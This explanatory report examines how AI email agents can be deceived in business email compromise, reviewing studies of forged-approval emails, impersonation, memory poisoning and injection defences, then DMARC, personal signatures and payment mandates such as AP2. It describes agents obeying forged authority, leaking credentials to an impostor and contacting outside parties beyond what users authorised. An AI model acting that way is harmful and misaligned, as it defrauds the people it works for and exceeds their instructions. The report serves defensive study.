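Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of these mistakes are unavoidable, and they give a short proof. Suppose the director's agent reads an email with a forwarded note in which she approves the supplier's new account. In one possible world she wrote the note, and in another a thief did. If everything the agent can see is identical in both worlds, it must act with the same probability in both. Call this probability *p*. When the note is a forgery, the agent wrongly goes ahead with probability *p*. When the note is real, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*. Then:

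chance of obeying a forgery + chance of refusing a real approval = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If an agent obeys only 5% of perfect forgeries, it also refuses 95% of the real approvals that look just like them, because nothing in the email distinguishes the two. A more intelligent agent, or a human assistant who saw only the email, would have the same problem.

The proof applies only when the two worlds look exactly the same to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this depends on what the agent can check. If the agent can ask the director, or look up something the thief couldn't have changed, the worlds no longer look the same and the agent can make fewer errors of both kinds, so the result is best read as a reason to give agents such checks.

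Shapira and colleagues make the stronger claim that instructions cannot be authenticated reliably because a language model processes orders and data as the same kind of text. They therefore see prompt injection as inherent to these systems rather than a fixable bug. This seems right about a model on its own but too strong about a whole system, because the surrounding software can track which text came from the director's logged-in session and which came from the inbox. That software can block a payment even if the model has been fooled.

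Results from newer models partly support both arguments. The emails with forged approvals worked on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% of cases and on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. That is an improvement, but 63.3% is still high, particularly since the emails had been tailored to another company's model. An attacker who tailored them to GPT-5.4 would presumably succeed more often.

The improvement is larger where the agent already has the information it needs. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, which had no attacker, a colleague's email asked for one thing the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one she hadn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outside party in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside communication needed her approval, GPT-5.2 still did it in 12% of scenarios and the other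 two never did. This is the fifth of the five cases, in which an agent exceeds a real instruction, and both better models and clearer instructions help a great deal.

Knowing the user's habits also helps. The same researchers told agents what a certain person could request, then had that person request something more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with 29.9% of these requests when it had no history, but only 7.0% after seeing some ordinary requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

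The developers have since replaced the models in all of these experiments, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The rates for a determined attacker may have risen or fallen, because the attacker can use the newer models too.

### The limits of telling an agent to verify

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to check who is asking. The Varonis agent had been told exactly that when it sent Dan the credentials. Wu and colleagues compared several remedies on the same set of attacks, which makes their results more useful:

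| Defence | Share of attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| General warnings and markers around untrusted text | 71% to 73% |
| Instruction to distrust unsupported claims about the mailbox | 60.6% |
| A second model that looks for suspicious content | 70% to 71% |
| A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's task | 37.5% |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use for the task | 26.7% |
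| Software that checks the claim with the email provider | 0% |

The first few defences rely on a model to judge whether a text is true. The more successful ones restrict what the agent can do, or look up the answer somewhere the attacker can't reach. Wu and colleagues designed the last defence to counter their own attack, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It also relies on the email provider knowing the true state of the mailbox, so it couldn't check a claim that a supplier has changed banks.

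Filters for prompt injection do little to catch false claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with one email in each pair claiming an authorisation the user hadn't given. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test is slightly unfair because the filters were built to catch planted instructions and these emails contained none of the usual ones. It is still relevant, though, because a fraudulent notice of changed bank details doesn't contain them either.

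Training a model to resist injected orders can make it more likely to obey them. A Llama model sent unauthorised replies to 54% of the emails that claimed authority when the user had authorised it only to read emails. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, SecAlign, did so for 88%.

More detailed instructions can work better than a general order to verify. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) had one simulated agent try to extract private information from another and used software to improve each side's instructions in turn. They scored the results by "leak velocity" rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Leak velocity is 100% if the defending agent reveals everything in its first action and 0% if it never reveals anything. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model.

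Direct requests scored only 3.4%. The score rose to 76.0% when the attacking agent claimed that the person concerned had consented and that the matter was urgent. It fell to 2.5% under a new rule that the defender must get confirmation from that person. The attacker then sent the confirmation itself, in the person's name but from its own email account, and the score rose to 42.2%. Finally, a fixed procedure that made the defender verify the sender's identity at every step, and contact the person directly if necessary, reduced the score to 7.1%.

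Zhang and Yang also tested the last procedure on 100 other scenarios, and the score again fell, from 32.4% to 4.9%. The procedure barely helped GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model, perhaps because the model couldn't follow such detailed instructions. In a live test with GPT-5.1 and a real Outlook account, the impersonation worked in three of five trials, even though the messages were clearly fake.

The impersonator in the simulation used its own address, so the evidence of fraud was visible to the agent, and the procedure made the agent check it. The same goes for Dan's outside Gmail account. Ordinary software could compare addresses every time without relying on a model's judgement. But when an attacker writes from the right account, there is no difference in the address for the agent to find, however detailed its instructions are.

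### When the thief has the mailbox

A thief who breaks into a finance director's real email account can also give orders to any AI agent that accepts them from her address. She is safer if she gives orders only through the agent's own app, unless the app uses the same login as her mailbox. Once the thief controls the agent, he can ask it who pays the suppliers and which invoices are due instead of reading through years of correspondence. He can then have it write to the accounts clerk from the director's address in her usual style.

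An agent may not be able to tell that someone has taken over its owner's accounts. A researcher working with Shapira and colleagues used his own address to email two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. He posed as their owner and told them that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. When he offered other proof, one replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof."

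But the agents had checked whether the owner's Discord account was stolen by asking that same account, and a thief would also have claimed to be the owner. Each agent also took the other's agreement as reassurance, although both relied on that account. If a director loses control of her mailbox and warns her agent from a personal address, the agent could likewise reject her warning and follow the thief's orders.

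The damage can outlast the break-in if the agent has a long-term memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent assistants false information by email or calendar invitation, such as a new address for a colleague, without needing to break into anything. The assistants stored it about 98% of the time. In roughly 60% of cases, it later changed what they did when their users made an innocent request, such as asking them to email that colleague. A thief with access to the mailbox could leave a false phone number or bank account in the agent's memory, and changing the password wouldn't remove it. In the study, screening what the assistants stored and what they later recalled made the attack much less successful.

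Varonis recommends limiting an agent's access according to who or what triggered the task, and requiring human approval before the agent writes to anyone for the first time. Either measure could have kept the customer list from going to an outsider. But they do little to protect the accounts clerk, because the clerk hears from the director every week and the agent has written to the clerk before. The director's approval protects the clerk only if it comes with evidence that someone in control of her mailbox can't produce, such as a signature made with a key kept elsewhere or her answer on a different channel.

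## What does a signed email prove, and has signing reduced fraud?

Much business email already carries a cryptographic signature, which the sender's mail server adds automatically. This signature authenticates the domain after the @ sign rather than any one person. A finance director can also sign messages with her own key, though few people do. Both kinds of signature work the same way, and what they prove depends largely on which people or software can use the key.

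### How a signature works

Signing software first computes a hash of the message, which is a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from any text. Changing one digit of an account number produces a very different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to write another message with the same hash.

The software then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. RSA, a method that email has long used, shows how this works, here with absurdly small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash is 5. The software raises the hash to the power of the secret key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

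5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14

The signature is 14. The recipient's software raises it to the power of 3, using only the public key:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5

It also hashes the message it received. If that hash is also 5, the signature is valid. If a thief has changed the account number in transit and the new hash is 6, the check fails. To sign the altered message, he would need the secret 7, which he could work out in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. With a real 2,048-bit key, he would have to factor a number with more than 600 digits.

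A valid signature shows that someone or something with the secret key signed this exact text. It doesn't show that the text is true or that a human read it. The recipient also has to know whose key it is, because an impostor can create a key pair in seconds and produce valid signatures with it.

### Three checks on one supplier email

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks and writes from accounts@supplier.example about the $48,000 invoice. The director's mail server can make three checks before her agent reads the message. All three use the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where domain owners publish records about their domains.

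The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the sending server. The supplier lists the servers that may send mail for its domain, and the director's server checks whether the sending server is on that list. But an email has two sender addresses, a return address that the servers exchange and the From address that the reader sees. SPF checks the return address, not the From address, so a thief can use his own domain in the return address, pass the check, and still display the supplier's domain in the From line.

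DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a signature that the supplier's server adds to the email. The server hashes the body, including any attached invoice, and some of the headers, which are the lines at the top such as From, To, Subject and Date. It must include the From line. It signs the result with the domain's secret key and adds the domain's name, so that the director's server can fetch the public key from the DNS. The check fails if anyone has altered the account number since the server signed the email. But the signing domain can differ from the one in the From line, so a thief can sign the message with his own domain.

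The third check, DMARC, closes this gap by tying the other two to the address that the reader sees. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current rule, which comes down to this:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain matches From) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches From)

A "strict" match requires identical domains. A "relaxed" match, which nearly all domain owners use, also accepts related subdomains, so a signature from billing.supplier.example counts as a match for supplier.example.

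| Email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own email | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A thief puts the supplier's domain in both addresses | Fail | No valid signature | Fail |
| A thief shows the supplier's domain in From but sends and signs with his own | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A thief uses a lookalike domain throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The lookalike domain passes because the thief owns it. Herr and Levine say that DMARC doesn't address similar-looking domains or false display names. The million fake invoices of August 2026 relied on false display names.

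DMARC also verifies only the domain, not the name before the @ sign. If the supplier's mail system lets a warehouse worker send as "accounts", the email passes. A thief's email can also pass if the supplier's SPF list includes a carelessly run server he can use, or if he controls a forgotten subdomain and the supplier accepts relaxed matches.

### What happens to an email that fails

The supplier publishes a policy stating how it would like other companies to treat mail that fails DMARC. With "none", it expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it calls such mail suspicious, and receivers typically move it to the junk folder. With "reject", it calls the failure a clear sign of misuse, and receivers may refuse the message. Practitioners call the last two settings enforcement.

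The receiver makes the final decision. Herr and Levine's standard forbids receivers to reject a message solely because the sender's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, they should treat the policy as "quarantine", because genuine mail can fail the checks too. A forwarding service sends from a server that isn't on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. The standard therefore advises against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists, which could include almost any company with ordinary staff. Herr and Levine also acknowledge that few receivers take the recommended precautions and that "reject" policies frequently block mailing-list messages.

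Quarantine may protect an AI agent less than it protects a person. A busy director rarely opens her junk folder, but an agent searching for "new bank details" might read every folder, including junk, unless its email tool excludes it.

The sender's policy is also useless if the receiver ignores failed checks. Hu and Wang (*End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, 2018) sent forged emails to their own accounts at 35 email providers and got some into the inbox at 34. The providers have changed their systems since then, so this result is not a current failure rate.

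### The new DMARC standard and DKIM2

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the revised DMARC on 20 May 2026 and moved it onto its standards track, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026). The revision doesn't change what a pass proves, but one addition lets a domain owner set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, which helps against a thief who invents one such as "payments.supplier.example".

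A bigger change may come from DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM. A DKIM signature stays valid if a criminal resends the message to thousands of other people, but it breaks when an honest mailing list edits the message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that each system that sends the message on should sign the time and the addresses it is sending from and to. A system that edits the message would also record how to undo the edit, so that the recipient can check the original signature. This would make it harder to pass off an old email as a new one, though a timestamp can't show that the director has since withdrawn her approval.

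DKIM2 was still a draft on 1 November 2026. Major mailbox providers didn't yet support it in August, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026), and a companion draft on good practice from the IETF (2026) doesn't settle how DMARC will work with it. Receivers would have to support ML-DSA-44, a US standard signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Its signatures are 3,228 characters long, about nine times as long as a typical RSA signature.

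On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm, but said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. The public can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the methods that sign today's email, but the announcement strengthens the case for moving email to post-quantum signatures soon.

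### How many domains use DMARC?

DMARC can help protect a company from forged supplier emails only if the supplier sets it up for the supplier's domain. Setting it up for the company's own domain isn't enough. This weakens the supplier's incentive, because the supplier does the work while its customers are the ones who might otherwise pay a thief.

Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reported a scan of nearly all of the top 100,000 web domains on 14 August 2026. The table also includes two larger surveys, EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), which covered 1.8 million domains, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026), which covered 5.5 million. The Fortune 500 figures are also from EasyDMARC.

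| Domains scanned | Publish a DMARC policy | Ask receivers to quarantine or reject |
|---|---|---|
| 99,300 top web domains | 58.1% | 37% |
| 1.8 million top domains | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| 5.5 million domains | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| Fortune 500 companies | 95% | Over 80% |

The rates fall as the samples grow, presumably because the larger samples include more small and neglected websites. Chenard runs an email-authentication firm and EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, so both benefit if readers conclude that adoption is too low. But anyone can look up the DNS records they counted.

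None of these samples represents suppliers. The closest may be the domains in Chenard's scan that appeared to receive mail through Microsoft 365, which many businesses use. After he adjusted for the domains' popularity, 89.4% of them had a DMARC policy and 68.3% of those enforced it, or about 61% overall. If suppliers are similar, roughly four in ten don't ask receivers to quarantine or reject email from a thief who forges their exact domain, though the receiver's spam filter might still catch it.

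Many of the remaining domain owners probably fear blocking their own mail. A company may send invoices from one service, newsletters from another and payslips from a third, and each needs the right SPF or DKIM settings. DMARC lets the owner ask receivers for reports on which servers send mail using its domain. In Chenard's scan, a fifth of the domains with a policy had no address for the main type of report, so their owners can't see which legitimate mail would fail the checks if they started to enforce.

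### What happened when big providers required authentication

The large mailbox providers have pushed senders to authenticate their mail. Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail in 2022. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users then fell by 75%. Since February 2024, Google has applied stricter rules to anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and Yahoo has adopted similar ones. Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with rejections for senders who don't comply, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

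The 2024 rules produced another large drop. According to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion over the year. If both numbers cover the same messages, Gmail users still received about 143 billion unauthenticated ones.

Unauthenticated mail could fall by 65% without any fall in forgery. Suppose that 100 unauthenticated messages reach Gmail, 95 from shops and newsletters that never set up DKIM and five from thieves. If 65 of the honest senders fix their settings, the count falls by 65%, but the thieves still send five messages. Those five become easier to find because they are now among 35 unauthenticated messages instead of 100. That is a real benefit, and Google credits the earlier requirement with helping it block billions of malicious messages.

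Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires SPF, DKIM and DMARC from domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts, but a DMARC policy of "none" is enough to comply. The rule covers only consumer mailboxes, as a company reply under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* explains. Microsoft held off extending it to businesses because DMARC can break their complicated mail systems, so the rule doesn't cover the accounts clerk's mailbox. A scammer who sends one careful email a day also stays far below the 5,000 threshold.

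Single organisations can give better before-and-after evidence, because they know which domain the criminals were forging. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, reported in 2016 that DMARC had reduced phishing emails by 300 million that year. Criminals had been forging its real domain in bulk, which is the case DMARC handles best. However, the figure counts emails rather than successful frauds, and some of the criminals may have moved to lookalike domains.

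### Has any of this reduced losses?

These figures from Google, Microsoft, the tax authority and the domain surveys don't measure how much money victims lost, so they can't show that signing has reduced losses from BEC.

The FBI's totals don't settle the matter either. The share of top domains with a DMARC policy rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025, according to EasyDMARC, while reported BEC losses rose slightly. But DMARC's effect could be too small to show up in the totals. It is roughly:

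reduction in losses = *f* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

Here *f* is the share of losses that begin with a forged domain, *b* is the share of those that DMARC initially prevents, and *s* is the share of the prevented losses that scammers recover by switching to another method. Nobody knows *f*, because the FBI doesn't divide losses by method. Suppose it is 20%, DMARC initially prevents 60% of those losses, and scammers recover half of the prevented losses by registering lookalike domains. Total losses then fall by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%. Reported BEC losses fell by 6% in 2024 and rose by 10% in 2025, so a reduction of that size couldn't be distinguished from ordinary yearly variation.

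DMARC is still worth having because its mechanism against exact forgery is sound and it makes scammers do extra work even when they switch to another method. Software can detect a lookalike domain by comparing the sender's address with the one on file, whereas a perfectly forged From address would match. It is not known whether this saves 1% of BEC losses or 20%.

### Signatures that belong to a person

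Domain signing can't help with a hijacked mailbox, because the thief sends through the real server, which signs the message like any other. A personal signature might help, and the two main standards for these are S/MIME and OpenPGP. With S/MIME, an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular email address or person. OpenPGP users normally exchange public keys themselves or rely on other people to vouch for the keys.

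The secret key may be in a file on the director's laptop, inside a smart card that signs without releasing it, or on her company's mail server. If the server holds the key and signs whatever she sends, a thief who logs in with her password can sign as her. If the key is in a card on her desk, he can read her mail but can't sign as her.

Few people have ever used either standard. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, the program OpenPGP is based on. Only a third managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. Software has improved since then, but when Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022) analysed 27 years of email at one German university, in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities*, they found signatures on only 2.8% of emails. Only about 5% of the university's users had ever used S/MIME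 or PGP. People who read mail in several programs signed less, probably because each program needs access to the key.

At such a low rate, the clerk can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. If the director signs 2.8% of her genuine emails and a thief signs none of his, an unsigned email multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/0.972, or about 1.03. If she signs every payment instruction, a missing signature is strong evidence that something is wrong. So the company gains little by making signatures optional. It has to require them for payments and have the clerk refuse instructions that arrive without one. This is much easier between a director and a clerk in the same company than between the company and hundreds of suppliers.

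People can also misread signatures. Garfinkel and Miller (2005), in *Johnny 2*, tested an email program that coloured each message according to whether the sender had signed it and whether the program had seen that signer before. The colours made participants less likely to fall for impersonators overall, but attacks from entirely new addresses still worked. A scammer with a lookalike domain is also writing from a new address, and he can get a valid certificate for it.

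An email program can also wrongly show that a message has a valid signature. In *"Johnny, you are fired!"* (2019), Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues forged the appearance of a valid signature in 14 of 20 email programs that supported OpenPGP and 15 of 22 that supported S/MIME, without breaking the cryptography. Some attacks placed a genuinely signed message inside a false one, and the program applied the valid result to the wrong text. Others drew a convincing "valid signature" symbol in the email itself. These programs may have been fixed since.

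A sender could fool an AI agent even more simply by writing "signature verified" in the body of an email, which the agent may mistake for a report from the mail software. The agent should get the result from the software that did the check, through a channel that senders can't write to. Mail servers already record their findings in a header called Authentication-Results, but Clayton and colleagues point out that it is reliable only within the organisation that added it. A company that shows this header to its agent must first remove any copy that arrived from outside.

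### The five cases, and an agent with a key

The table compares domain signing with two ways of handling a personal key. It assumes that the forged domain has an enforced DMARC policy.

| Case | Domain signing | Personal key that only the human can use | Personal key that the agent can also use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged domain | Fails | No valid signature | No valid signature |
| Lookalike address | Passes | No valid signature from the real person | No valid signature from the real person |
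| Hijacked mailbox | Passes | No valid signature, unless the thief also has the key | Valid signature, if the thief can give the agent orders |
| Deceived agent | Passes | No valid signature, unless the human signs without checking | Valid signature |
| Agent misreads or exceeds a real instruction | Passes | No valid signature, unless the human signs without checking | Valid signature |

A deceived agent passes every domain check because it sends through the director's real account. Her company's server signs the email, the domain in the From line matches, and the clerk's software correctly reports that the message is authentic.

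A personal signature that only the director can make would stop that email, provided the clerk insists on one. But she would then have to look at each payment, and she uses the agent partly to avoid that. She may therefore be tempted to let the agent use her key. Many people would do this without thinking, by leaving the key in a mail program that signs everything automatically. The clerk could then conclude from the signature only that the message came from the director or from software acting for her, which the domain check had already shown. The signature could even do harm, because the clerk may treat it as proof that the director approved the payment herself.

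The director needs to see the amount, the payee and the account number on a display the agent can't alter, and her signature has to cover those details. Otherwise, a deceived agent could describe one payment to her and have her sign another. Keeping the key on a smart card isn't enough if the card stays unlocked in the laptop while the agent works there. Requiring a button press for each signature isn't enough either if the screen shows only "Sign this message?".

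A better arrangement would give the agent its own key, so that the clerk can distinguish its messages from hers. DKIM already allows a domain to have several keys, each under a label called a selector. Clayton and colleagues note that a company can use selectors to delegate signing authority and can withdraw it at any time. A company could sign all agent-sent mail under one selector, never use its other keys for that mail, and have the clerk's software display "sent by an agent". This would be a private convention, though, so an outside supplier's software wouldn't be set up to interpret the selector.

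SPF, DKIM and DMARC have no field that shows whether a person or an agent sent a message. DMARC authenticates only domains. The closest established label is the Auto-Submitted header, which the IETF defined in 2004, mainly to prevent endless loops of automatic replies. An agent's mail software could set it to "auto-generated", but the label is voluntary and doesn't show whether the director approved the email.

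If a company invents its own label and begins the name with "X-", as many private headers do, DKIM2 in its current draft won't sign it. Any server along the way could then add or remove "X-Sent-By-Agent" without breaking the signature. DKIM2 would protect Auto-Submitted, which isn't on the draft's list of exceptions. Even a protected label wouldn't show what the director had allowed the agent to do. That would take a mandate, which is a signed statement of the agent's permissions.

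## Can a signature prove what an agent was allowed to do?

The finance director signs a mandate once, and her agent attaches it to each request it makes under that permission. The clerk's software checks that her signature is valid and that the request fits the terms she signed. She doesn't have to sign every payment, and the agent never gets to use her key.

Suppose she wants her agent to pay Friday's invoice into the supplier's usual account. In plain fields, her mandate might look like this:

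| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | The finance director, acting for the company |
| Agent | Her email agent, identified by its public key |
| Action | Pay invoice 2207 |
| Payee account | The supplier's account ending 3306 |
| Maximum amount | $48,000 |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 p.m. |
| Single use | Yes |
| Signature | Made with the director's key, on her phone |

The agent signs the payment request with its own key, which has to match the public key in the mandate. The clerk's software would then treat altered requests as follows:

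| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| The same invoice, but a thief's account | Rejected, wrong account |
| $84,000 instead of $48,000 | Rejected, over the maximum |
| The same payment a second time | Rejected, if the software records which mandates it has used |
| The same payment on Monday | Rejected, expired |
| A copy of the mandate sent by another agent | Rejected, wrong key |
| The correct payment, for goods that never arrived | Accepted |
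| The correct payment, an hour after the director changed her mind | Accepted, unless the software checks for withdrawals |
| A thief's account, after he tricked the director into signing a mandate for it | Accepted |

The clerk has to refuse requests that arrive without a mandate, as with personal signatures. A thief can then no longer get a payment through by forging the director's domain, registering a lookalike or breaking into her mailbox, because none of these provides the key on her phone. A deceived agent can still use the mandate, but only to pay this invoice into this account.

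### Linking the director to her agent

The clerk's software has to identify the director's key and her agent. South and colleagues propose doing this with OAuth and OpenID Connect, two systems that websites already use.

South and colleagues illustrate OAuth with a traveller who lets an online calendar read her itinerary from an airline. The calendar can keep this access while she is offline, and an agent working alone needs this too. OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth. When someone signs in to a shop with a Google account, Google is the "OpenID provider" and issues an ID token, a signed record of who logged in.

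The proposal adds two more tokens:

1. The director logs in to the provider and receives her normal ID token.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which contains an identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations. An AI company could do this automatically when she creates the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.

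A third party verifies both ID tokens with the provider, checks the director's signature on the delegation token, and confirms that the references match. If a thief combined her delegation token with his own agent's ID token, the references wouldn't match. The third party then compares the request with the permission.

A service can easily skip that last step, and if it checks the tokens but ignores the limits, it treats the agent as if it were the director. South and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme sometimes depends on outsiders to enforce the limits. The scheme also reduces privacy, because the OpenID provider can see which services the agent uses. As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the agent can show without going through one central provider.

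### Payment mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), the current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away. AP2 is designed for shopping, but it is the most detailed public example of how mandates could work.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. The payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. The merchant first signs the checkout (the final basket and price), and both mandates contain a hash of it. A thief who steals a payment mandate therefore can't use it for another basket.

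If the user is present, she approves the final checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software. AP2 forbids language models there, so that a deceived agent can't change what she sees. The screen could be part of a wallet app, a browser or a phone's operating system. She confirms with something like a fingerprint, and the software signs.

A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate in advance that sets limits. A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets an agent buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. When the agent finds the trainers, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and presents both mandates. The merchant and the payment companies check that the open mandate contains this agent's public key and that the purchase meets every limit they are responsible for checking. If their software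 doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the check as failed. The merchant can also ask for the user to approve the purchase herself.

| Document | Who signs it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | The merchant's systems |
| Open mandates, and closed mandates when the user is present | The user, or the agent's provider on her behalf | Her wallet app, phone or browser, or the provider's systems |
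| Closed mandates when the user is away | The agent | The agent's software |
| Receipts | The merchant and the payment processor | Their own systems |

The provider in the second row is the company that supplies the agent. When the company signs on the user's behalf, the signature proves only that the company recorded her approval, so everyone else has to trust its app and security. AP2 requires the provider to keep its key where the agent can't access it.

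The merchant's signature would be useful for supplier invoices. In UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 plugs into, the checkout mandate includes the merchant's signature, which the buyer's side then signs along with the rest of the mandate. If suppliers signed invoices this way with a key kept outside their email system, a thief who broke into a supplier's mailbox couldn't produce a valid invoice with his own account number.

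AP2 doesn't yet protect the account number, though. Its payee field has an identifier, a name and an optional website. That may be enough for a card purchase, where the buyer doesn't enter the shop's bank account, but the supplier swindle uses the real supplier's name with the wrong account number. The first version of AP2 supports cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers are planned for later. Most BEC payments go by wire or ACH. AP2 lets others define new limits and new types of mandate, so a company and its bank could add an account number, or create a mandate for changing a supplier's bank details.

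Details like these are easy to get wrong. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, so a limit of $50,000 would be written as 5,000,000, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. Software that misread the unit could allow payments a hundred times larger than the user intended.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, according to *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the user authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes this record as evidence for settling disputes afterwards rather than a way to stop a bad payment.

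### Reused, passed on or withdrawn

In a replay attack, someone reuses a genuine approval. AP2 makes this harder by tying each closed mandate to one checkout and each open mandate to one agent's key. But the agent could still use the same open mandate for two purchases at once. Under AP2's rules, the agent must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so enforcing this rule depends on the ordinary software that controls the agent's key. The payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Aviv and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found replay flaws in AP2's first version, some of which version 0.2 addresses. Lan and colleagues' remedy, a single-use number, adds about 3.8 milliseconds to a transaction.

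Agents also pass work to other agents. Suppose the director's agent may pay three suppliers up to $50,000 each, and it asks a bookkeeping agent to pay one of them up to $5,000. The bookkeeping agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys tokens that enforce this cryptographically. Whoever holds one can add restrictions before passing it on but can't remove any. Delegation from one shopping agent to another is out of scope for the current version of AP2.

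Narrowing each permission doesn't prevent harmful combinations. Suppose one mandate lets an agent update supplier records and another lets it pay suppliers at the account on file. Each looks reasonable on its own, but a deceived agent could put a thief's account on file and then pay it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and concluded that limiting combined actions is one of the two main unsolved problems.

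Withdrawing a mandate is difficult because the signature remains valid after the director changes her mind. The clerk's software has to check a current list, so South and colleagues include an address for checking it in the delegation token. AP2 relies more on short expiry times. It recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but it leaves management through a separate wallet or phone out of scope. Someone whose agent has been deceived would probably want to cancel its mandates without going through the agent's software.

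When the software checks for approval also matters. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. If the director's agent queues a payment at nine and she cancels it at noon, a check made at nine won't catch the cancellation, so the software has to check again just before the money leaves.

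### One record for people and agents

*Provable Authority* describes a system built around that final check. It is a white paper by executives of ChainIT, which sells a payment product, and it contains no test results. Blackburn and colleagues argue that the problem predates AI agents, since a human finance director can also act on a permission that the company has already changed, or approve a payment whose account number someone later alters.

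Their system therefore keeps one record of authority for everyone. In their example, a finance director called Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She gives a purchasing agent a much narrower permission, covering approved cloud-service suppliers only, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass this permission on. It never receives the company's bank login and can only propose payments, which go through these steps:

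1. Software computes a hash of the exact payment, including the destination account.
2. It checks the payment against the authority record and the company's rules, and checks that nobody has withdrawn the permission.
3. It reserves the amount against the agent's limits.
4. If the rules require human approval, the approvers sign off on that exact hash, and the software checks everything again.
5. The system issues a credential that is valid for this one payment and expires within seconds or minutes.
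6. Software at the connection to the bank recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

The reservation prevents two requests from drawing on the same money. Suppose the agent has $5,000 left for the month and proposes two payments of $4,000 at the same time. Both could pass if the software only checked the balance, but it reserves the first $4,000 before issuing a credential, so the second request fails.

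The last step matters most for business email compromise. If someone changes the beneficiary's account after Jane has approved a $60,000 wire, the hash changes and her approval no longer applies. This check works equally well when no AI is involved.

For withdrawn permissions, Blackburn and colleagues allow the software to use a recent status report instead of asking for a live answer each time, provided that:

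age of the status report ≤ the shorter of the limit for the payment's risk and the limit in the company's policy

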